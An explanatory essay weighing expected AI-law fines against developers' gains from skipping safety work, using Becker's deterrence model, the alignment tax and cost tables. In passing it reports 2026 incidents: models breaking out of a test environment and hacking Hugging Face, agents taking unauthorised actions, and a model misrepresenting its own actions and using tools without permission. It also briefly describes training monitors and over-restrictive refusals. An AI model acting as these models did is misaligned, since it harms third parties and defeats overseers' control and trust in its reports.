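# Do AI fines outweigh the gain from skipping safety? Expected sanctions and the alignment tax

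## When a fine is large enough to deter

Governments have begun to use fines to make AI developers do safety work they might otherwise skip. Whether this works depends on how the expected fine, which is its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, compares with the gain from skipping the work. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (*Red Teaming AI Policy*, 2025). But a developer that skips safety work saves money and time at once, and it pays a fine only if a regulator finds the breach, proves it and collects.

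### The condition for compliance

The American economist Gary Becker gave the comparison between sanctions and gains its standard form. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treated law-breaking as an ordinary economic choice, in which a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. On this account, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives. Becker counted tax evasion, white-collar offences and traffic violations as crimes, so a company that breaks a safety rule fits the theory fairly easily.

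In his notation an offence brings an income Y, and with probability p the offender suffers a punishment worth f. The expected utility of the offence is then p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where the function U converts money into satisfaction. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, which economists call a risk-neutral firm, U drops out and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Now let Y stand for what the firm makes by breaking the rule over and above what it would have made by obeying. This is the gain from noncompliance, G. The product pf is the expected sanction, S. Breaking the rule pays when G is larger than S, so the firm complies when

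S ≥ G.

At exact equality the firm has no reason to prefer either course, and economists usually assume that it then obeys.

This inequality includes neither the harm that the breach does to other people nor the size of the firm. A start-up and a trillion-dollar company that face the same G and the same S should therefore make the same choice, even though the fine would ruin the start-up and barely affect the larger company's finances.

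### The alignment tax as the gain

The alignment tax is the extra resources, lost performance or delay involved in building an AI system safely, compared with building it without the safety work. It is not a government tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, counts developer time and computing power as well as money.

A developer that skips safety work avoids the alignment tax, so the tax can stand in for G. The LessWrong entry describes two extremes. If there is no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, G is zero, and no fine is needed. If the tax is total, safety work destroys all the system's usefulness, and G equals the entire value of the product. According to the entry, real systems will probably fall somewhere between, and the kinds of tax (money, performance, and time) differ considerably in size. The entry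 also reports two responses distinguished by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Developers can become willing to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it. In the inequality, a fine makes developers more willing to pay by raising S, while research that reduces the tax lowers G.

Unlike the alignment tax, G, the gain a fine must outweigh, covers only the safety work that the law requires. If a developer's full safety programme would cost €50 million and the law requires €30 million of it, a fine has to outweigh €30 million. The other €20 million is voluntary regardless of the fine.

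The gain from skipping safety work is the cost saved minus the fees lost, since some customers will pay for safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the reputational damage from such accidents, so a safer model is worth more to them, and the provider recovers part of its safety spending through higher access fees even though its own reputation never suffers. In Tsoy's model the provider may still spend too little, because the fees do not capture all the value that its safety work creates.

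That correction matters least for the most severe risks. Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many other harms fall on third parties, and that firms have less reason to invest in preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It also warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to rivals that put speed first. For severe risks, then, customers offset little of the alignment tax, and competitors may add to it.

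### The expected sanction

Becker's single probability p hides several different ways in which a fine can fail to hurt. Separating them gives

S = q × a × d × F,

where F is the fine that the regulator announces.

The sanction probability, q, is the chance that a breach is detected and ends in a penalty decision. Somebody must notice the breach, an authority must open a case, and its investigators must prove it. If each step succeeded six times in ten, q would be only about 0.22.

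The paid share, a, is the fraction of the announced fine that the government collects after any appeals. Courts sometimes reduce or annul fines, and some firms never pay. If a court halves a fine and the firm pays the rest, a is 0.5.

The delay discount, d, converts a fine paid years later into its value on the day of the breach. A firm that earns 10% a year on its capital can set aside €62 today and have €100 in five years, so a €100 fine due in five years costs it €62 now. The formula is d = 1/(1 + r)^t, where r is the firm's yearly return and t is the number of years until payment. For a fast-growing firm that earns 20% a year, d falls to 0.40 over the same five years. If the legal system charged interest on the fine from the day of the breach, at the firm's own rate of return, d would return to 1.

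Suppose, for illustration, that the fine is €100 million, q is 0.2, a is 0.7, and the firm pays after five years. At a 10% discount rate, d is 0.62. The expected sanction is then 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.62 × €100 million, or about €8.7 million, so a firm that stood to gain €10 million by breaking the rule would still break it. To deter a gain of €100 million, the regulator would have to announce a fine of about €1.15 billion, or 11.5 times the gain.

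The next table starts from that example and repairs one factor at a time.

| Case | Expected sanction from a €100 million fine | Fine needed to outweigh a €100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| Example as given | €8.7 million | €1,150 million |
| Every breach ends in a penalty (q = 1) | €43.5 million | €230 million |
| Firms pay every fine in full (a = 1) | €12.4 million | €805 million |
| Firms pay at once (d = 1) | €14.0 million | €714 million |

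The factors multiply, so the smallest one, here q, offers the most room for improvement. Even with certain detection, the €100 million fine would fall well short of offsetting the €100 million gain, because appeals and delay would still cut its value by more than half.

Becker pointed out that a government can substitute larger fines for a higher probability of punishment. Police, investigators and judges cost money, while announcing a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. If offenders care only about the product of probability and punishment, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few enormously. But once F reaches a legal maximum, any further deterrence has to come from the other factors. Raising F may also lower those factors. Becker raised the possibility that judges and juries become unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe, which would lower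 q. A firm will also spend more on lawyers when there is more money to save, so it may pay a smaller share of a larger fine. The €1.15 billion fine in the example is therefore better read as a minimum, since it assumes that q and a don't change.

### Removing the gain or charging for the harm

The inequality gives the smallest fine that will deter a firm, but not what lawmakers should aim for when they set a penalty. The literature contains two answers to that question.

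Some penalties are designed to take away the gain from an offence. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote, in a rule Becker quotes, that a punishment must outweigh the advantage of the offence. A few statutes apply this idea directly. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) cites an American environmental law under which the penalty must at least equal the economic value that delaying compliance may have for the polluter. The AI case is similar, because much of what a developer gains by skipping safety work may also be time.

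Other penalties are meant to equal the harm. Becker derived this rule by asking which fine would minimise the total loss to society. If catching offenders cost nothing and every offender paid, the best fine would equal the harm done by one more offence. Where enforcement costs money, the fine should also cover the cost of catching the offender. The fine then works as a price, so a firm breaks the rule only when it gains more than everyone else loses. Becker accepted such violations, but a legislature that has banned a practice outright presumably does not.

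If a regulator can measure everything exactly and catches every breach, a fine equal to either the gain or the harm will deter any act that does more harm than it yields in gain. The two fines differ in effect when enforcement is imperfect and the harm is many times the gain. Suppose that skipping a safety measure saves a developer €100 million and causes €10 billion of damage. With the factors in the worked example, a fine equal to the gain has an expected value of €8.7 million, which is too small to deter. A fine equal to the harm has an expected value of about €870 million, which is more than enough to deter, even with no adjustment for the chance of escape. Under the same factors, a harm-based fine deters as long as the harm is more than about 11.5 times the gain. A gain-based fine deters only if someone multiplies it to make up for imperfect enforcement.

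Measurement errors widen the gap between gain-based and harm-based penalties. Polinsky and Shavell imagine someone who gains $1,000 from a harmful act, a gain the court measures as $950. Under a gain-based penalty he keeps $50, so he goes ahead whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000. Under a harm-based penalty, the court could misjudge the harm badly and he would still owe far more than $1,000. They also modeled a hypothetical population of one million people whose gains and harms were each spread evenly from $1 to $100. Errors of up to $1 in measuring both quantities cut social welfare by 32% under gain-based liability and by less than 1% under harm-based liability. With errors of up to $25 for harm and still up to $1 for gain, the losses were 35% and 4%.

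If offenders know in advance which way the court will err, Polinsky and Shavell can rank harm-based liability higher only when errors about harm are small enough. For the worst accidents that people fear from advanced AI, estimates of harm could be wrong by far more than a quarter. A penalty based on realised harm would also be zero for a developer that breaks a safety rule and, through luck, harms nobody, although it took the same risk as a developer that did cause harm.

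AI laws that cap fines at a share of a company's turnover base the cap on neither the gain from a violation nor the harm it causes. Bentham wanted fines to vary with the offender's wealth. Becker objected that the best fine depends on the harm and the cost of enforcement, not on the offender's wealth. A turnover cap is closer to Bentham's view, but it is based on past sales, while the reward for reaching the market early may come from future sales.

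### When a 3% chance is enough

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) reach a much more optimistic result than the worked example. They model compliance with India's 2023 data protection act as a game. A company can spend 10 crore rupees a year on compliance (a crore is ten million), or save the money and risk a fine of 250 crore, the statutory maximum for failing to safeguard data, plus a reputational loss of 100 crore. It complies if the joint probability of a data breach and a sanction is above 10/350, or about 2.9%. At the 15% probability they assume, the expected loss is 52.5 crore, more than five times the cost of complying. They call the figures illustrative and conclude that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the maximum fine.

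The calculation favors the regulator because it uses the maximum fine and assumes the company pays all of it at once. Applying the paid share and delay discount from the worked example to the fine, while leaving the reputational loss whole, raises the threshold to about 4.8%, which is still low. The threshold stays low because compliance costs little relative to the penalty, as it does under much ordinary regulation. *Red Teaming AI Policy* reports estimates that the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. If the firm pays promptly and in full, a €35 million fine needs only slightly more than a 1% chance of being imposed to outweigh a €400,000 compliance cost. That is the Act's highest fixed sum, and lesser breaches carry lower ones, but even a fine one-tenth the size would need only about an 11% chance.

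The penalties can fail to deter when G includes more than saved compliance costs. With the Indian penalties and a 15% probability of punishment, breaking the rule is profitable once the gain exceeds 52.5 crore. At a gain of 175 crore, the regulator would have to punish half of all violators to deter the violation. Above 350 crore, no probability is high enough, because a company certain to pay the fine and lose its reputation would still profit.

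A frontier developer may well have a gain of this larger kind. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes fierce competition for market dominance among frontier AI firms, which creates short-term pressure that conflicts with long-term safety. It also finds little evidence that the major developers would be unable to pay for the harm they cause, which suggests that, for them, the problem is more the size of the gain than a lack of funds. Safety work that costs a few million euros may also delay a release by weeks. If a rival uses those weeks to win customers who then stay, G includes years of profit on those customers. That profit does not appear in a compliance budget, so a regulator who estimates G from the budget will set it too low and wrongly conclude that a 3% chance of punishment is enough to deter.

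### What the test assumes about the firm

The inequality applies to a rational, risk-neutral firm with one decision to make. Any of these assumptions could fail, and some failures would raise the fine needed to deter the firm while others would lower it.

A firm that is rational in this sense is deterred by its best estimate of the expected sanction, even if that estimate is wrong, and Becker explicitly did not assume perfect knowledge. If the true q is 0.2 and the firm believes it is 0.05, it counts the €100 million fine in the worked example as about €2.2 million instead of €8.7 million. Under a new law with few penalty decisions, firms have little to base an estimate on and could as easily guess too high as too low. The person who decides may also have different interests from the company. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's release might discount a fine due after he leaves at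 a rate far above 10%.

A risk-neutral firm considers a 20% chance of losing €100 million and a 2% chance of losing €1 billion equally bad. A risk-averse firm would consider the rare billion-euro loss worse, so large, unlikely fines would deter it more than S implies. Such fines would deter a risk-seeking firm less than S implies, and it would respond more to changes in the probability of punishment than to changes in its size. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had the stronger effect, and he inferred that the offenders preferred risk. But burglars and car thieves are a poor guide to how corporate boards respond to risk, so evidence about companies is needed.

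The assumption of a single decision is the least realistic of the three. Developers make the same choice with each model, and they watch what their rivals choose. They can also do something between obeying and breaking the law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* examines this middle ground, which it calls "avoision". It argues that high compliance costs give firms a reason to escape as many of the AI Act's requirements as they can, while heavy penalties give them a reason to respect its letter. A firm that restructures a product so that a duty no longer applies keeps much of G and faces almost no S.

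Repeated audits can also help the regulator. Darapaneni and colleagues consider an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching any given fault in one audit and about a 69% chance over three. The chance rises with each audit only while the fault persists. A developer that skips a test before release commits the breach once and gets its head start immediately.

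## What a developer gains by skipping safety measures

A developer that skips safety work gets a head start, keeps the money the work would have cost, and may end up with a more capable model. Paul Christiano describes two responses to the alignment tax, paying it and reducing it, and treats the tax as a single quantity. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike that draws on his work on OpenAI's early assistant models, divides the tax into three parts, which makes each easier to price.

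### Three taxes

Leike's performance tax is any loss of ability in the aligned model compared with an unaligned version. The development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who rate its answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to make a newly trained model aligned enough to release.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already made a similar division. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it about as soon. Each of Leike's taxes weakens one of these, although the two schemes don't match exactly. A developer can often make up for lost ability by giving the model more computing power for each answer, which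 turns the performance tax into an operating cost.

Kokotajlo argued that the kind of competition determines which disadvantages make a project lose. In his extreme case, the first sufficiently capable system improves so quickly that its owners gain a decisive advantage. A rival project whose system is twice as capable and costs half as much still loses if it takes 100 days longer. In a gradually accelerating economy full of competing AI systems, the same 100 days would hardly matter, and ability and cost would decide which project wins.

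### Lost ability

The performance tax is the easiest of the three to study in a laboratory, because researchers can give a model the same test before and after safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of this tax, in 2021. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues examined reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They found that training a model to reason made it less safe. Further training on safety data restored its safety but significantly reduced its reasoning accuracy on three benchmarks. Of the two safety datasets they tried, the one that restored more safety also reduced accuracy more.

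Huang and colleagues called the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, at least when developers train for reasoning first and safety second. Other researchers have since tried to avoid it, for instance by freezing, during safety training, the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods shrink the tax but leave a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) introduces a method meant to preserve general ability, which selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for outcomes that a program can verify. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if there is no drop. A model that reasons better after safety training therefore scores the same as one whose reasoning hasn't changed, whereas Leike's definition allows the tax to be negative.

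Test scores don't translate directly into money. Leike's solution is to ask how much extra computing power the safer model needs to match the less safe one when people use it. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one pays 100%. If it needs four attempts on one task in ten, the tax is 30%, since three of the four attempts are extra. (Leike's essay gives 40%, which also counts the first attempt.)

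For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, a 10% tax would come to $100 million a year. Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who build software on a model can easily switch to another. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose safety restrictions hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely, though he noted they differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

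### The bill for the work itself

Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. He thought most of that effort would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. If so, the percentage should fall as models become more expensive, unless developers do more safety work on them, as he expected they would.

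More recent figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which described how it divides its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026. For research driven by AI systems, the share was about 12%. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Anthropic also acknowledged, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that computing power is an incomplete measure because some safety research depends more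 on people.

The prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale allows a rough conversion into dollars. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a report that Anthropic spent more on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. If half of $7.3 billion went to research, which is only a guess, 6% of the research share would be about $220 million for six months, before salaries. Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive" in the prospectus but gives investors no figure, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* pointed out.

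OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and testing. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to larger, more expensive automated investigators, which examine what the model did with its tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If those runs made up a quarter of the company's computing bill, monitoring would add 5% to the whole bill. OpenAI will not charge customers for the overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the expense reduces its own margin.

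These sums are much larger than €400,000, one estimate in *Red Teaming AI Policy* of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act. The other estimate, an increase of up to 17% in development costs, matters more to a large developer. In 2023, it cost roughly $100 million to train a model with 10^26 computing operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53, and 17% of that is $17 million. But much compliance work, like Leike's alignment work, probably doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the model, so the percentage may be too high for the largest ones.

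Compliance costs can vary widely in other industries. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, cites estimates that an average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, and that quality rules add 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel in nuclear plants. The labour figure mostly reflects staff time and paperwork, while the nuclear figures come from rules that change how firms must make the product. AI rules that require a developer to retrain a model would be closer to the nuclear case.

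### What a delay costs

Preparing a safety document can cost far less than the delay it causes. For example, American federal agencies must prepare an environmental impact statement before major projects. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a 2014 government report that found a statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million and took an average of 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years, to complete.

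AI developers measure their delays in weeks or months. According to Leike, the steps that turned GPT-3 into an assistant took about nine months. His team collected prompts and sample answers, trained the model on them, gathered human comparisons of its outputs, used these for further training and tested the result. Once the team could reuse data and code, the process took about three months. He did not expect the time to keep falling, because the same methods would stop working on models whose output people struggle to evaluate.

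In 2026 the leading developers halted some of their own work for safety reasons, and these halts are the best available evidence of how long such delays last. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety policy. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It wrote in the August announcement that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. The only published figure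 is an estimate by outside experts, quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that the computing used to investigate the hack cost between $4 million and $15 million. This excludes the cost of the pause itself.

Anthropic's halt appears to have lasted longer. The company told The Next Web's readers in August that it saw no need to slow down. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It has not published the cost of the pause.

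GPT-6.1 Astra was nearly ready to sell, with a release planned for October, when OpenAI said on 28 September that it would hold the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had misrepresented its own actions more often than earlier versions and had used outside tools without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so it did not lose the whole investment. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). Customers therefore waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an update than OpenAI had planned, depending on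 the intended October date.

Jain's explanation suggests that OpenAI could have accepted a less capable model instead of a delay. She said that a developer has to balance keeping a model within the scope of its task against making sure it doesn't neglect the work, even when it meets obstacles, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026). GPT-6.1 had overcome the "laziness" of earlier models but overstepped its limits more often. A more timid version might have been ready in October, but with lower performance.

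Neither company has put a figure on the cost of these delays, but Anthropic's accounts indicate the scale. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports sales of $11.6 billion for April to June 2026, and Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the following quarter, or about $183 million a day. A late release costs a company only the extra sales the new model would have brought, because customers keep paying for the older models. The table estimates these lost sales for a company with Anthropic's third-quarter sales, using the lengths of OpenAI's training pause and of the longest possible wait for GPT-6.2. The percentages are assumptions.

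| Extra sales from the new model | Lost per day | Lost in 14 days | Lost in 47 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9 million | $128 million | $429 million |
| 10% | $18 million | $256 million | $858 million |
| 20% | $37 million | $511 million | $1.7 billion |

A developer that skips the delay gains the profit on these sales, which is smaller than the revenue. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter was 11%. The margin on additional sales is probably higher, since the company has already paid to train the model, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. A training pause may also delay a release by less than the length of the pause if other preparations continue.

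Mowshowitz's commentary allows a rough check on the percentages. He considers Anthropic's 45% growth over the third quarter slow by its own standards. He mostly blames a period when its models looked weaker than its rivals', but also mentions data retention problems and claims of a seasonal dip. Each ten percentage points of quarterly growth on a base of $11.6 billion are worth about $1.2 billion, or $13 million a day. That is around 7% of daily sales, which falls between the first two rows of the table. But this figure measures the effect of weaker models, which may not have resulted from a safety delay.

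### Why a few weeks matter

If a developer had no rivals, a delay would only postpone its profits. At a 10% annual discount rate, postponing a stream of profits by two weeks reduces its value by about 0.4%. When rivals keep releasing models, the developer loses some of those profits altogether. Suppose a new model would be the best on the market until a competitor overtakes it on a fixed date 60 days away. A two-week delay would take up 14 of those 60 days, or 23% of the time in which the developer could charge for having the best model.

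The lead changed hands that quickly in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz describes Astra as impressive in the third quarter, then judges Anthropic's Opus 5.5 clearly the best offering, at least until GPT-6.2 arrived. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 on the day that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, it said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. A company that leads for seven or eight weeks at a time loses a good deal if it gives up two of them.

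How long the damage lasts depends on how easily customers can switch models. Leike observes that businesses can switch easily, which suggests that they leave a late developer quickly but also return quickly once it catches up. The loss would then be close to the figures in the table. If customers sign long contracts or rebuild their software around a rival's model, the loss continues after the late release and could be several times larger. The available evidence doesn't show which pattern is more common.

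Delays to training also leave equipment idle and slow research. Anthropic has to pay for much of the computing capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. It spent at least $40 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a pause that left a tenth of its capacity unused for two weeks would waste about $56 million. OpenAI reduced this loss by continuing smaller training runs and evaluations. Anthropic rates 26% of its research and development work as led by Claude, under human supervision, so restricting the use of its newest models inside the company also slows work on their successors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus treats using models to develop their successors as the core of its business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to close this loop.

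Owners may care more about growth than about any single quarter's profit. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets lowered Anthropic's valuation by about 4% on news of the slower third quarter. That is $60–80 billion at the $1.5–2 trillion valuation CNA cites for the share sale. The figure is a poor estimate of what a delay costs, because these markets can be thin and the news reflected more than late or weak models. But it helps explain why a board might resist a delay even when the lost sales look affordable.

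### Safety work that pays for itself

Some safety work costs a developer nothing, or even earns it money. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. In human evaluations, raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training that made the model follow instructions also made it useful, so the performance tax was large and negative. He adds that this comparison leaves out the content restrictions and other safeguards that may make a model refuse legitimate requests.

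Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the same argument about business customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports him as saying that companies want models they can easily control and understand. Anthropic's rapid growth fits this, but the company sells itself as the safe choice and so has an interest in the claim. Its slower growth in the quarter when its models looked weaker suggests that customers care at least as much about ability.

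Safety work can also benefit a developer by preventing accidents. Before the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which models used tools. The hack led to an investigation, a halt to some uses of its models and weeks of engineering work. Too little safety work therefore caused part of the August delay, so a developer that counts the whole delay as alignment tax overstates what it would save by skipping safety measures.

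Whether monitoring would have been the better choice depends on how often such accidents happen. If the 20% monitoring overhead applied to all the computing in a training programme, 70 days of work would take 84. Monitoring would then make up the lost time only if it prevented a two-week halt about once every 70 days of work. If it covered half of the computing, preventing one halt every 140 days would be enough. A developer would also have to count legal costs and lost trust, and OpenAI's sums do not include the harm to the victims of the hack.

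### The part that the law requires

Most of the costs described so far fall outside G, the gain from noncompliance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because the model missed the company's own standard. Anthropic paused after incidents of its own. Neither company said that a law had required it to stop in these cases, and if no law did, a fine could not have punished it for continuing.

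Voluntary safety measures can become mandatory. In a lawsuit filed in June, Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. Such an order would turn a voluntary delay into a legal duty. So would a law requiring developers to follow their own published safety policies. A developer that expects such a law has a reason to promise less, since every promise would become legally binding.

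G also excludes required work that the developer would do anyway. Suppose a law requires monitoring, and a developer already monitors its models because it fears another hack. Skipping the monitoring would leave the developer worse off, so the requirement adds nothing to G and needs no fine to enforce it. To estimate G, a regulator would therefore have to know what the developer would do without the law, and no published account separates that work from the work done only because the law requires it.

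A required step delays sales only if it holds up the release. If a law demands a ten-day evaluation that the developer can run while it prepares the launch, there is no delay, and G includes only the cost of the evaluation. If the evaluation must come last, the 10% row of the table puts the value of those ten days at about $180 million in sales. A failed evaluation costs even more, because the developer may need weeks of retraining, as with GPT-6.1. Skipping a required test therefore also lets a developer avoid finding a problem it would have to fix, so the gain is largest for the developer with the most reason to expect a bad result.

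### Automated compliance

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will make much of this work cheap. Its two authors, who describe themselves as being on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, expect future systems to probe other models for weaknesses, run safety tests, watch for incidents, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators. The cost of reaching any given level of safety would fall as AI improves. This would shrink G, the gain from skipping safety, so a smaller expected sanction would be enough to deter it.

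The paper proposes to build this expectation into statutes through an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only when software can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. Its example is a rule about exporting models that could help an untrained person make a pathogen. The rule would take effect one month after the government finds a tool that decides which models are covered, with error rates of at most 1% and a price of at most $10,000 per evaluation. Firms would then know the most they could have to pay for this step. The paper acknowledges the risk that dangerous models could arrive before the tool does, so the law would not yet apply when people needed it.

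Some evidence supports the prediction that staffing will become cheaper. At Anthropic, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' activity each week for further automated review, and staff receive only about 50 of the most serious. Having people read all 100,000 would cost far more. But part of the money saved on salaries goes to computing power instead, as with OpenAI's 20%. Developers also keep extending their checks as models become more capable, so the cost of a fixed level of safety can fall while the total bill rises.

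An inefficient compliance system could still be affordable. Leike considered using AI systems for alignment research that would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without an alignment tax. If safety restrictions make the AI eleven times as expensive to use, the research costs 11% of the budget. Customers don't compare such a system with a rival's, so a handicap that would ruin a commercial product may be tolerable.

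Automation reduces the cost of delay less than any other part of G. Software can shorten a test or run it at night, but it cannot shorten a waiting period fixed in the rule itself, as the paper points out. The paper's example is a six-month wait before a developer may distribute the weights of its most advanced model, the numbers someone else would need to run it. If a similar rule held back a commercial release, a company with Anthropic's sales would lose about $3.3 billion in revenue at the 10% row of the table, however cheap the paperwork became. AI progress may even raise this part of G, because the more of a developer's research its own models do, the more work it loses each day it cannot use the newest one.

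## The penalties that AI laws allow

The fine a regulator announces, F, cannot exceed the legal ceiling. In the European Union, the ceiling for a large AI developer is a share of its turnover, or total sales in a financial year. California and New York instead set a fixed dollar ceiling for each violation.

### Fines on model developers in Europe

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). Article 99, which sets the higher maximum of 7%, mostly concerns products and uses of AI. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces the rules on models. These rules began to apply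 in 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that tested carefully and still missed a danger should therefore avoid a fine, while one that chose to skip the tests has little defence on this point.

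Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that broke the Act's rules, withheld or falsified information, ignored a corrective measure, or denied the Commission access to a model it wanted to evaluate. The same 3% ceiling applies to all four grounds. A developer that skips a test and then hides the fact therefore risks a fine for the concealment as well as for the breach. The article doesn't specify whether two fines in one case could add up to more than 3%.

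The maximum fine is also the same for paperwork and safety breaches, so a provider that never publishes the required summary of its training data faces the same ceiling as one that releases a model without checking whether it helps people build weapons. Any difference between their fines depends on the Commission, which must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and set a fine that is "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

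That list omits the developer's gain, whereas Article 99 lets authorities consider financial benefits gained or losses avoided through the breach. The word "dissuasive" probably still gives the Commission room to consider the gain under Article 101, since a fine smaller than the gain would not be a deterrent. But a company could argue on appeal that a fine based mainly on its profits was disproportionate. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so the paid share, a, could in principle be more than 1.

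### What a developer must not skip

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

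Article 55, as given in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires the evaluation to follow protocols "reflecting the state of the art" and to include adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. The developer must also document the tests. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the risks to address include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

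Breaking these duties produces several of the savings that make up G, the gain from noncompliance. A developer that skips adversarial testing saves the cost of the tests and perhaps some days before release. A developer that runs the tests, finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway saves the weeks of retraining needed to fix it. Both break the law, but the second usually gains more, and its own test records make its breach easier to prove.

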